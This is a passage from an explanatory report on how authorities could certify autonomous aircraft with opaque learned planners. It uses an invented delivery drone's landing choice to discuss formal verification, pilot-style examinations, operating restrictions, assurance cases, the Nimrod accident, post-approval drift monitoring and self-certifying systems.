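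Investigators can rerun the frozen network and change the recorded inputs one at a time, which will often locate the fault even though the learned planner remains opaque.

### Writing the decision as rules

One way to certify a system is to leave the final choice to a program that engineers can read and verify, not to the network. Fisher and colleagues divide control of an autonomous system into three layers for this purpose.

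The reactions layer handles fast, continuous control, such as the autopilot that holds the gliding speed in the invented aircraft. The rules layer applies written rules to a symbolic description of the situation, such as "field 12 is long enough". The principles layer deals with situations that the rules do not cover, or in which every option breaks a rule. For example, an aircraft about to crash may have to choose between entering a closed area with nobody in it and coming down among people. Fisher and colleagues expect a competent remote pilot to enter the closed area and tell air traffic control, and software that replaces the pilot needs the same order of priorities.

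Each layer needs different evidence. Engineers can test and simulate the autopilot, and they can use logic to check written rules. Although they cannot list every situation the principles layer will encounter, they can verify that the software always puts people before the aircraft. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues knew of no industrial-strength system that worked at the rules layer.

Webster and colleagues tried out this kind of checking on the UK's rules of the air, which human pilots have to follow. One of these rules forbids an aircraft to taxi on an aerodrome's apron or manoeuvring area without permission. Leaving out the location, a simple version in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, is

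□ (taxiing → permission).

The box means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second". A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach and searches for one that breaks the formula. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that leads to that state. If it finds none, the engineers have a proof that the formula holds for all the states in the model.

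Even this short formula requires engineers to decide how long a permission lasts. If "permission" stays true once the tower has granted it, an aircraft cleared in the morning could taxi all day without breaking the rule. Engineers have to settle many such questions because the rules were written for people. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) puts the full document at about 15,000 words and describes formalising all of it as impractical. A proof therefore covers the rules that the engineers selected, as they interpreted them.

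In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues started with a simplified model of a control system and later added probabilities to it. A model can differ from the software used in flight, so Webster's group also checked a decision-making program directly. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) explains that they wrote this program as a "belief-desire-intention" agent, which keeps its beliefs, goals and chosen plans as separate, readable items. The checker could therefore examine both an action and the reasons for it. The check showed that the program met the selected requirements for human pilots.

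*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) states what such a proof should establish: the agent never deliberately makes a choice that it believes to be unsafe. The paper writes this as

□ B ¬bad,

where B means "the agent believes" and ¬ means "not". The order of the symbols matters. B ¬bad requires the agent to believe that nothing is wrong, whereas ¬B bad requires only that it does not believe something is wrong. An aircraft that has not yet looked at a field has no belief about people in it, so it could land there under the second formula but not under the first. For landing sites, the maker should clearly use the first.

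### A landing program and its missing rule

To use this route, the maker of the invented aircraft has to split the planner. A learned component reads the camera images and reports measured facts, such as the number of people in each field. A conventional program then chooses by three rules:

1. Ignore any field that is too short or out of gliding range.
2. Of the rest, choose the nearest field in which the camera has looked and found nobody.
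3. If people appear in the chosen field, start again from rule 1.

Engineers need to check that the aircraft never heads for a field unless its program has recorded the field as empty. The program records whether each field is long enough, whether it is in range, and whether people are present, absent or not yet checked for. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations for one field and 1,728 for three fields, which a model checker can explore almost instantly. Forty fields have about 10⁴³ combinations, so the engineers would have to prove the property for a few fields and then show that it still holds when more are added.

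The checker finds a counterexample in which the motor stops with three fields in range and the program picks the nearest. The aircraft glides towards it for 30 seconds, descending by about 60 metres, and then people walk into the field. The other two fields are now out of range, so no rule applies, and the aircraft continues towards the people. A tester could easily miss this case, because it requires people to arrive just after the other fields have gone out of range.

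The maker now has to decide, in the principles layer, what the aircraft should do when no empty field is left. A sensible rule would be to steer into a hedge or a pond and accept the loss of the aircraft. A certifier can read this rule, disagree with it and ask for another, and a coroner can do the same after an accident. Nobody could do this if the preference were encoded only in a network's weights.

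Like the proof about the football network, this proof depends on the camera. If the camera misses a picnic, the program follows every rule and still lands the aircraft on people. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* states that the guarantees cover the system's decisions, not their external effects.

The proof may also leave out time, because a model checker normally counts steps rather than seconds. If the program takes three seconds to compare forty fields, the aircraft will have travelled 75 metres and lost 6 metres of height, and the chosen field may no longer be in range. Some checkers accept timed models, but these take more effort to build. The proof also depends on assumptions about physical conditions such as wet grass and gusts, and about whether the autopilot follows the program's commands. Flight simulation can supply part of what the proofs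 leave out, and Webster, Cameron and colleagues combined the two in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*.

Splitting the planner moves the opacity from the choice of field to the camera software. This is an improvement because anyone can check the network's count of the people in a photograph, but there is no answer to look up for which of forty fields is best. However, the original planner may have learned to recognise things that no rule mentions, such as the colour of boggy ground, so using rules might result in worse fields on average. For a decision that nobody can stop, a somewhat worse choice that a certifier can check seems preferable, unless tests show that the difference is large.

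### Examining the software like a pilot

Authorities already approve decision-makers whose inner workings they cannot see when they license pilots. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, compares the two approvals behind every US Navy flight. Engineers clear the aircraft by reducing risk, and they certify only that it is safe in the hands of a qualified pilot. The pilot's qualification rests largely on trust. A helicopter pilot completes a syllabus and faces an oral board, and then a commanding officer decides whether to trust that pilot's judgement when something unexpected happens. An aircraft without a pilot lacks the person the Navy's clearance relies on in those situations. Costello found no existing method for certifying an aircraft to make the decisions itself.

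An examination for the invented planner could follow the same stages as a pilot's. It would begin with a simulated motor failure over empty farmland in daylight, then add crosswinds and failing light, and end with a failure over a village fair. Examiners would mark the decision record, so the planner would get no credit for a lucky landing. It would then spend some months recommending landing fields on real flights without acting on its choices.

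Costello studied flight tests of a system that landed a helicopter in unprepared landing zones, a task the Navy reserves for qualified pilots. In one test, someone drove a golf cart into the zone to see whether the aircraft would break off its approach. The system could complete the task under controlled conditions, but not when it met conditions that its developers had not anticipated and in which a pilot would use judgement. These results are for one system, but they show that passing easier tests can be a poor predictor of performance in harder ones.

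A human examination rests on assumptions that software does not satisfy. The most important is that a candidate who passes a sample of tasks is competent at the rest. An examiner who sees a student avoid fields with two, five and ten people can safely assume the student would avoid one with twenty, because the student understands why people matter. The small football network would also avoid a 300-metre field with two, five or ten people, so it would get full marks on thirty scenarios with small groups, but it would choose a field with 13 or more.

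Fisher and colleagues note that a written examination works for humans partly because their memory is limited, so they have to reason. A maker, however, can train a network on every published scenario, and the network may then do well in the examination but poorly elsewhere. The authority would therefore have to keep its scenarios secret and replace any it had used.

Human licensing tests also leave out what examiners take for granted in a person. A pilot wants to survive, knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and notices if a wing has come off. Fisher and colleagues suggest going through the human licence and identifying each such assumption, so that engineers can turn it into an explicit requirement. For the landing planner, one such requirement might be never to choose a frozen lake, even if it looks flat and empty.

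Software also does not learn from supervised experience as a trainee does. A young pilot who makes a frightening approach will probably be more careful next time, but a frozen network will repeat the approach exactly. Its months of supervised flying are useful only as evidence. If the maker retrains it on what went wrong, the authority has a new candidate to assess. The result also applies to the whole fleet, so an examiner who wrongly passes the planner puts it in 100 aircraft, whereas the same mistake about a human puts one bad pilot in the air.

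Software has some advantages as a candidate. It never tires, and examiners can repeat the same emergency as often as they like with one thing changed. Running a single landing with every crowd size from 0 to 50 takes 51 simulations and exposes the football network's fault at the fourteenth. An examination for software should consist mostly of such sweeps, with a smaller number of secret scenarios to catch what the sweeps leave out. This can establish that the planner behaves well across the conditions the examiners varied, but not that it has the judgement a commanding officer looks for in a pilot, which must extend to conditions the examiners did not think of.

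Human qualification may be more useful as a source of requirements. The task in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (Costello and Xu, 2020) is to certify a controller that selects a landing site, which is almost the same task as for the invented aircraft. Costello's dissertation breaks down what qualified pilots do into basic requirements and analyses the resulting specification with a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs. One rule makes a landing zone invalid if its elevation or the wind is outside limits. The method produces eight yes-or-no assessments, so Costello could list all 256 possible combinations of answers. This preserves what pilots know without assuming that software generalises as they do.

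Costello also studied when a system has too little information to decide. He simulated 729 combinations of errors in a radar and an infrared sensor and derived a formula that predicts the resulting error in an object's position. A certificate for the invented aircraft could set a limit on this kind of error. For example, it might let the program choose freely among fields when it can locate each field's edges to within 5 metres, and otherwise require the program to head for a field that the company surveyed beforehand.

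### Restricting where the system decides

The company can also fly only where a bad decision would do little harm. Suppose the aircraft needs a strip 5 metres wide and 60 metres long to slide to a stop, which is 300 square metres. Over villages with 500 people per square kilometre, if one person in ten is outdoors and they are spread evenly, the average number of people in such a strip is

500 × 0.1 × 0.0003 = 0.015.

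With 20 forced landings a year, a planner that picked strips at random would hit somebody about once every three years, but only about once every 330 years over farmland with 5 people per square kilometre. Restricting flights to sparsely populated land is therefore attractive when the algorithm is opaque, because this estimate requires no evidence about how the algorithm works or performs.

But a planner can do worse than pick at random. The football network tends to pick crowded places, and even thinly populated farmland occasionally hosts a county show. A restriction that limits the harm whatever the planner chooses has to account for the worst place within reach. With a 10 m/s tailwind, the invented aircraft can glide about 2 kilometres from a height of 120 metres, so the company would need to know where gatherings are and keep its routes that far from any on the downwind side. Flying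 at 60 metres would halve the distance but leave the planner fewer fields to choose from.

The restriction also has to hold after a failure, because an aircraft with a dead motor can still glide out of its approved area. An earlier amendment of EASA's guidance on SORA lists the system that keeps the aircraft within that area among the matters that depend on the aircraft's design, alongside measures that reduce harm on the ground. Marking the area on the company's map is therefore not enough, and something on board has to prevent the planner from choosing a field outside it.

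Restricting where an aircraft operates can establish that the consequences of a bad choice are acceptable there, but not that the planner chooses well, so a good record over farmland gives the company little reason to expect approval over a town. Restriction also excludes most of the customers, since they tend to live in populated areas.

### The three routes in one landing

For its first approval, the maker could combine the routes by restricting the aircraft to farmland away from gatherings, letting the verified program choose the field, and focusing most of the examination on the camera software, because the program relies on its output.

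Suppose the camera software detects 90% of people in sweeps covering crops, clothing and light, and the program avoids everyone it detects. The rate over farmland would fall from one person hit in about 330 years to one in about 3,300. This calculation assumes the software misses people at random. If it mostly misses people lying in long grass, and they are mostly in the fields that look best for landing, the true figure could be close to the original 330 years. Even then, the company would have an acceptable case over farmland, because the restriction provides most of the safety.

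Random landings over a town would often hurt people, so the case for certification would depend more heavily than over farmland on the camera software and on the rule for when no empty field exists. A proof covers the rule but not the camera software, and an examination covers only some of what the camera will see. With present methods, an authority would have good reason to approve flights over farmland but refuse them over a town.

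### EASA's level 3 and military practice

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial blog summary of the opening chapters of EASA's draft Proposed Issue 03, describes two sublevels of level 3. At level 3A, a person safeguards the system remotely and can step in when it raises an alert. At level 3B, no human is involved. EASA's original roadmap made a similar division some years earlier, according to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*.

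The invented landing function could be at either level, depending on the mobile signal. With a working link, an operator who responds to an alert in 15 seconds has about 43 seconds of glide left to overrule the choice, though some of the fields will be out of range by then. Without a link, nobody can overrule it. The maker would be wise to build the case for level 3B, because a motor can fail where there is no signal.

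According to the same summary, the draft offers two forms of oversight intended to meet the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when alerted. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful human. Delegated oversight could work well for routes, where the system would resemble a run-time monitor. For landing sites, it risks repeating the problem, because a system that judges fields like a human will probably need its own learned component, which might share the planner's blind spots.

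The draft also contains an idea called "net safety benefit", under which an EASA board could lower a system's assurance level by one if the system demonstrably makes the whole operation safer. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a set floor. This could matter a great deal to the invented maker, because a one-level reduction might bring a level B landing function within reach of the draft machine-learning standard. The maker would have to show that the planner does better than a simple alternative, such as always gliding to the nearest surveyed field. According to the summary, EASA would accept data from "shadow operations", which resemble the planner's months of supervised experience.

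It is still unsettled who is responsible for a decision made under advanced automation. EASA's September 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities suggests that they ask this question but does not answer it. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority and always hold ultimate responsibility. That is workable in an airliner, which has two pilots at the controls. When an unmanned aircraft is behind a hill with no operator deciding, the only human decisions left are those made in advance, such as a written rule or a surveyed field. Read that way, the association's position is a strong argument for explicit rules and against letting the network choose.

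Military bodies have also mostly kept a human in charge. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, reports that the UK Ministry of Defence defines an autonomous system as one that can choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. But he found little sign that the ministry wanted designs that remove it entirely.

An unarmed supply drone falls outside the US directive on autonomous weapons, but it would still need a flight clearance from the US Navy. Costello and Xu wrote in 2020 that safety-of-flight clearances for unmanned aircraft required a qualified operator who could make decisions and bear ultimate responsibility for safe operation. A naval version of the invented aircraft would meet that condition on every ordinary flight. It would not meet the condition during the 58 seconds of a glide without a link, because only the aircraft could make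 the decision for which its operator would be responsible.

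## Judging the whole case and keeping the approval valid

The maker of the invented aircraft now has test results, proofs, field surveys, a monitor and measurements of its operators. None of these shows by itself that the aircraft is safe enough to fly. Somebody has to explain how together they support that conclusion, and somebody else has to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

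An assurance case is that explanation in writing. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns only safety. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the aircraft stays out of closed areas". The evidence might be a test report or a proof, and the argument is the reason for thinking the evidence supports the claim. Hawkins (2025) points out in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that such arguments make a conclusion probable rather than certain. A good case therefore also states the doubts that could defeat it.

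Suppose the company applies to make daylight deliveries over farmland. Conventional software discards unsuitable landing fields, and the learned planner chooses among the rest. The top claim, that the aircraft is acceptably safe for this use, depends on five other claims.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The aircraft stays out of closed areas | A trusted monitor takes over in time | Boundary calculation, simulated demands | The monitor and planner may share a position fault |
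| 2. Every field on offer is long enough and within reach | Written rules discard the others | Requirements tracing, glide tests | The map may lack a new fence |
| **3. The planner picks an unsafe field in fewer than 1 in 1,000 forced landings (rests on the opaque planner)** | A frozen planner that chose well in a large sample will choose well in emergencies | 3,000 surveyed recommendations, all safe | The sample came from flights with the motor running |
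| 4. Operators correct most visible route errors | Trained operators did so in realistic shifts | Interface test | Errors are rarer in real work |
| 5. A bad landing would seldom hurt anyone | Few people are outdoors in the approved area | Population data, list of local events | Some gatherings are not on any list |

A certifier can test how much the case depends on the planner by removing claim 3. Over farmland, an aircraft landing on strips picked at random would hit somebody about once in 330 years, so most of the case still holds unless the planner tends to choose crowded places, as the small football network did. Over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, the same calculation gives about three people hit a year, and the case fails.

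Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of doubt. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a surveyor's photograph of a power line across a recommended field. An undercutting doubt is a reason to think that the evidence, even if accurate, doesn't support the claim. The doubt beside claim 3 is undercutting. All 3,000 recommendations may have been safe, but the aircraft made them in level flight, and in a real emergency it would be gliding with its camera at a different angle. The maker could address this by switching the motor off during some of the survey flights.

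Hawkins also recommends keeping arguments about risk separate from arguments about confidence. The main case should cover whether the planner chose safe fields, with the surveyors' training covered in a separate argument linked to it. Otherwise a reader has to search through staff qualifications to find out what happens when the motor stops.

### What AMLAS and UL 4600 require

Claim 3 needs a detailed case of its own. Developers can build one for a learned component using AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Developers state what the whole system needs from the component, turn that into requirements for the model, justify the data, justify the training, verify the model on new inputs, and check that it still meets the requirements once installed. Much of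 this work resembles EASA's learning assurance, but AMLAS adds a template argument for each stage, with blanks for the project's own claims and evidence, so developers have to explain why their evidence is sufficient.

In the worked example, a car must recognise stop signs. One requirement is that it correctly detect a sign in 95% of the video frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. The developers convert this and two other requirements into a minimum score for the model, a "mean average precision" of 0.90, which must hold in rain, fog, glare and other conditions.

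Such requirements need careful wording. If a tester pools the frames from all the signs, a detector could pass even if it sees 19 signs in every frame and always misses the twentieth. Similarly, a landing planner could pass despite failing at the few village fairs in a test if the requirement averaged those results with results from hundreds of easy fields.

AMLAS covers models that developers train by supervised learning before delivery, though researchers have proposed a version for reinforcement learning. AMLAS also assumes that engineers have already identified the right safety requirements for the system. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, the York group has published a companion method, SACE, whose eight stages produce a case for the whole system in its environment.

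UL 4600 also concerns the whole product. It lists many topics, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that a manufacturer may leave out topics that do not apply to its vehicle. Philip Koopman, who worked with UL on its standard, calls it a set of requirements and "safety lessons learned". The standard's lists of prompts are useful because they remind a design team of mistakes other teams have made.

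The scope of UL 4600 includes lightweight unmanned aircraft, but ANSI's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) explains that the first edition's prompts were written with light road vehicles in mind. The invented maker would have to add its own prompts on subjects such as gliding range and wind. It could then use AMLAS to support claim 3 and UL 4600 to look for claims missing from the table, but an aviation authority would still have to accept the result.

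### When a supplier withholds the algorithm

Suppose the maker bought the landing planner from a supplier who delivers it as a sealed file and refuses to disclose the weights, training data or code, so the authority sees only test results.

Even if nobody can read a neural network, the authority loses evidence without its weights and training records. A proof needs the weights, and the football network's fault was found by proof, without anyone having to think of a crowd. The training records could have revealed the same fault by showing that the photographs contained no crowds. Without those records, the authority cannot even check whether the test photographs were in the training set.

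Direct inspection gives the authority the most information, because its engineers can follow up their own suspicions and run their own proofs. The benefit is greater for ordinary code. If the software that estimates battery charge uses the wrong constant below −10 °C, an inspector might spot the line in an hour, while test flights in summer would never reveal it. But the authority needs specialists to do this work, and a supplier who fears a leak may refuse to sell to aircraft makers at all.

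Under a confidentiality agreement, an independent assessor could examine the files and report only the findings. This protects the secret, and one specialist team could serve several authorities. But the authority has to rely on a summary, possibly by someone the supplier is paying. The authority should therefore choose the assessor and write the questions, such as "Do the training photographs include crowds of every size up to 50?" The assessor should also record a digital fingerprint of the file so the authority can check that the aircraft has the same version.

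Behavioural evidence alone requires no disclosure, and it concerns the finished product, which is what the FAA wants to examine. The authority can also keep its test scenarios secret. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) summarises a review of 329 publications that lists such "black-box testing" as one of five approaches to AI safety, alongside "white-box" analysis of how a system decides. The review found no framework that unifies the five.

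Behavioural evidence can miss rare faults. If a fault appears on 1 flight in 10,000, a test of 2,995 flights has a 74% chance of missing it. A fleet that flies 200,000 hours a year in half-hour trips would encounter that fault about 40 times a year.

Behavioural evidence may be enough for a route planner behind an independent monitor, because the monitor catches most of the dangerous errors. The authority should insist on at least an independent assessment of the landing planner. If the supplier refuses, the authority can treat claim 3 as unsupported and approve only flights for which the other claims are sufficient. The maker would be wise to agree on access before signing the purchase contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

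### Nimrod and the presumption of safety

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft had been judged safe in a safety case finished about 18 months earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part. The manufacturers had not properly closed or mitigated 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the inquiry on the widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe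 anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

Critics, of whom Nancy Leveson is the best known, see this as a fault of the method. Hawkins reports her argument that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for a conclusion and ignoring what contradicts it. A team whose task is to show that an aircraft is safe will naturally collect results that support that conclusion. Haddon-Cave described many military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies and wanted to rename them "risk cases".

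Nobody can examine an opaque planner's reasons, so a long record without accidents becomes the most persuasive evidence in the file. That makes it even more tempting to conclude that the system is "safe anyway."

The usual reply is that the bias is reduced when independent reviewers challenge the argument and doubts about it are recorded. Hawkins would have developers look for doubts each time they add a layer to the argument, and keep the answered ones on record. In his example, the developers of an insulin pump list low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection as hazards. They then learn from a report on earlier pumps that patients can also have an allergic reaction to the materials. They have to add this hazard to the list, but the omission also casts doubt on how they made the list, so they have to justify that process and watch for new hazards once patients are using the pump.

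Hawkins warns against leaving all challenges to reviewers at the end, because developers would then think only about the strengths of their case. But developers who believe in their product may record only the doubts they can easily answer. An outsider should therefore be able to add doubts and decide when an answer is adequate. Haddon-Cave notes that people with the skill to challenge a case are often missing, and that auditors tend to check the process rather than the substance.

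The maker could measure its reviewers' skill by planting errors in a draft, much as the company shows its operators simulated bad routes. If the reviewers find six of ten planted errors, they have probably missed about four in ten of the real ones.

It is hard to know how well any of this works. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, accept confirmation bias as a credible objection. Wilkinson, replying to Leveson, says that mature regimes such as the UK's have already dealt with most of her points, but concedes that nobody can easily prove that a safety case prevented an accident. The Nimrod was British, which weakens this reply, although its safety case came under military rules rather than those for industry. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. For an opaque component, the alternative is a set of test results with no stated reason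 why they are enough, which would be easier to misread.

### The Royal Navy's autonomous boat

A case can also have a gap where two organisations each expect the other to support a claim. The Royal Navy had this problem with the Autonomous Pacific 24, a standard small boat with added autonomy equipment. In October 2023 the Naval Authority Technical Group certified it for remote control with nobody on board, but only for experiments in limited areas. Baker and Balfour describe the process from the applicant's side in *Certifying for Operate Safely*.

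The safety argument for a crewed naval vessel has two parts. The "platform authority", which is responsible for the vessel's engineering, shows that the vessel is *safe to operate*. The Royal Navy, which operates it, shows that its people will *operate it safely*. This division became less clear when the crew was removed, because equipment took over some of their work.

In a collision involving the boat with nobody on board, for example, the people at risk are all on other vessels or in the water. The operating organisation managed this risk to outsiders while the boat still carried people, but the certifiers expected the platform authority to manage it once the boat was empty. The platform authority could provide an emergency stop that switches off the automation when the link fails, but it could not keep other people out of the area.

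Baker and Balfour explain that the commercial certificate for unmanned systems mainly covered basic functions, such as whether the boat started and stopped on command. It did not cover stopping distance or how far away the boat could identify an object. When regulators came to watch a trial, the project team had success criteria for its own experiments, but the regulators had no specific criteria for deciding whether the boat was safe.

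Baker and Balfour ask whether regulators hold autonomous vessels to a higher standard than crewed ones out of distrust. Some of the extra demand is reasonable, since the rules for crewed ships rely on centuries of experience and on a crew that can deal with surprises. The lack of approval criteria is harder to defend, because it is unfair to good applicants, who cannot know how much evidence is enough, and could help a bad applicant whose boat happens to perform well when tested.

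They propose that the platform authority should show that the boat behaves predictably and gives its operators enough information and adequate fail-safes, while the operating organisation would remain responsible for harm to other people. For the invented aircraft, the maker and the delivery company could divide the claims in the same way and name an owner for each. For example, the maker would show that the software discards fields near any mapped building, and the company would keep the map up to date. Hawkins's method has a marker for this, which links a claim about the design to a separate argument about operations.

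### Records and drift after approval

Approval applies to a particular aircraft in particular conditions, and both change, so the company needs records of ordinary flights as well as accidents. EASA's guidance covers explanations produced after a flight separately from what the operator sees during it. Post-flight explanations can be much more detailed because nobody is waiting to act on them.

If the planner recommends a landing field every three minutes, the fleet makes about four million recommendations a year. Storing the image and data for each one, at 2 megabytes, takes 8 terabytes, which fits on one large disk. The company should also keep every version of the planner that has flown, so that investigators can rerun the right one. A burning battery could destroy the memory on board, and the link may be down during the glide, so each aircraft needs a protected recorder for the last few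 minutes of data.

The same records can reveal drift, a gradual change from the conditions under which the system was approved. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* recommends continuous monitoring of the inputs and outputs of a learned component. The inputs drift if farmers cover their fields with plastic sheeting that did not appear in the training photographs. In "concept drift", the inputs look the same but the right answer changes, for example when a dry meadow becomes a bog after new drainage work upstream.

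Changes in the inputs are fairly easy to detect. The fleet records about 11,000 images a day, so if the share showing snow rises from 1% to 10%, the number of snow images rises from about 110 a day to 1,100. The company can then stop relying on the planner in snow before anyone is hurt.

Accidents are a very poor warning of drift. With 20 forced landings a year, a planner that meets claim 3 makes an unsafe choice at most about once in 50 years. Even if it became ten times worse, the company would wait five years on average for the first unsafe choice. To detect concept drift, the company has to keep sending surveyors to a sample of recommended fields. Repeating the original test every year would take about 3,000 visits each time. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* finds that practical guidance for this phase is still vague, or leaves the work to developers and operators.

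### Which changes reopen the approval

The assurance case offers a way to decide. A change reopens every claim whose evidence depended on the thing that changed.

| Change | Claims reopened | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| A corrected closed area on the map | 1 | Automatic check of the new file |
| A new explanation on the display | 4 | Repeat of the interface test |
| A different camera | 2 and 3 | New tests of the measurements and new field surveys |
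| A retrained planner | 1 and 3 | New route tests and field surveys |
| Flights over snow | 3 and 5 | Surveys over snow, new estimate of who is outdoors |
| Flights over a town | All five | Close to a new application |

Claim 1 must be reassessed after retraining, even though the monitor stays the same, because the new planner may head for closed areas more often. Retraining can also alter every weight in the network, so a fix for muddy fields might change how the planner ranks dry ones.

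The maker can reuse some of the old evidence for a retrained planner by running the new version overnight on the 3,000 recorded situations. If the new version picks the same field in 2,700 of them, the surveys of those fields still apply. The other 300 choices are fields that perhaps nobody has visited, and a survey now cannot show whether people were in them last June. The maker needs fresh recommendations and visits for these. It must also exclude any situation used in the retraining.

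The authority could agree to the tests and pass marks in advance, so that approving a routine retraining takes less time than the first approval. That would remove one reason to leave a known fault in the fleet. Software that learned in flight would continually reopen claim 3. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* says the FAA assigns such software additional oversight.

### Systems that check their own certification

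An aircraft could also check during flight whether the conditions of its certificate still hold. Fisher, Collins and colleagues call this self-certification in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*. The aircraft carries a "safety model", which lists the limits and assumptions from its certification, and a "self model", which describes its parts and what they can currently do. Monitors compare the two, and a decision-making program responds if a condition fails.

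Their example is an unmanned aircraft that must send its status to the user at least once a second:

□ ◇≤1 send(flight status, user).

The box again means "at every moment", and ◇≤1 means "within one second". In the self model, the antenna is working if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. When a health check finds damage, the monitor treats the aircraft as unable to send and reports a violation. The program might then determine that only reception has failed, find another way to communicate, or make an emergency landing.

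This would help the invented aircraft, which could detect a slow sensor or an unexpected wind long before anyone at the company read the records. It could then, for instance, restrict itself to surveyed fields. But it could not approve new conditions for itself, and Fisher and colleagues do not expect such a system to.

The main weakness is that people can make mistakes when they translate a safety case into monitors. Fisher and colleagues plan to write the monitors by hand at first, because safety cases are long, informal documents from which software cannot easily extract exact conditions. The antenna example contains such a mistake. Its monitor treats a broken antenna as proof that the aircraft cannot send, but if "working" means that the aircraft can both send and receive, a broken antenna shows only that it cannot do at least one of them. The program in the example can correct the error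 by checking again, but a simpler design might land the aircraft unnecessarily.

The monitors also check only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, using the aircraft's own sensors. Suppose the landing planner's certificate is valid for up to 50 people in view. If the camera software detects only 12 people in a crowd of 200, the aircraft will report that it is within its certified conditions.
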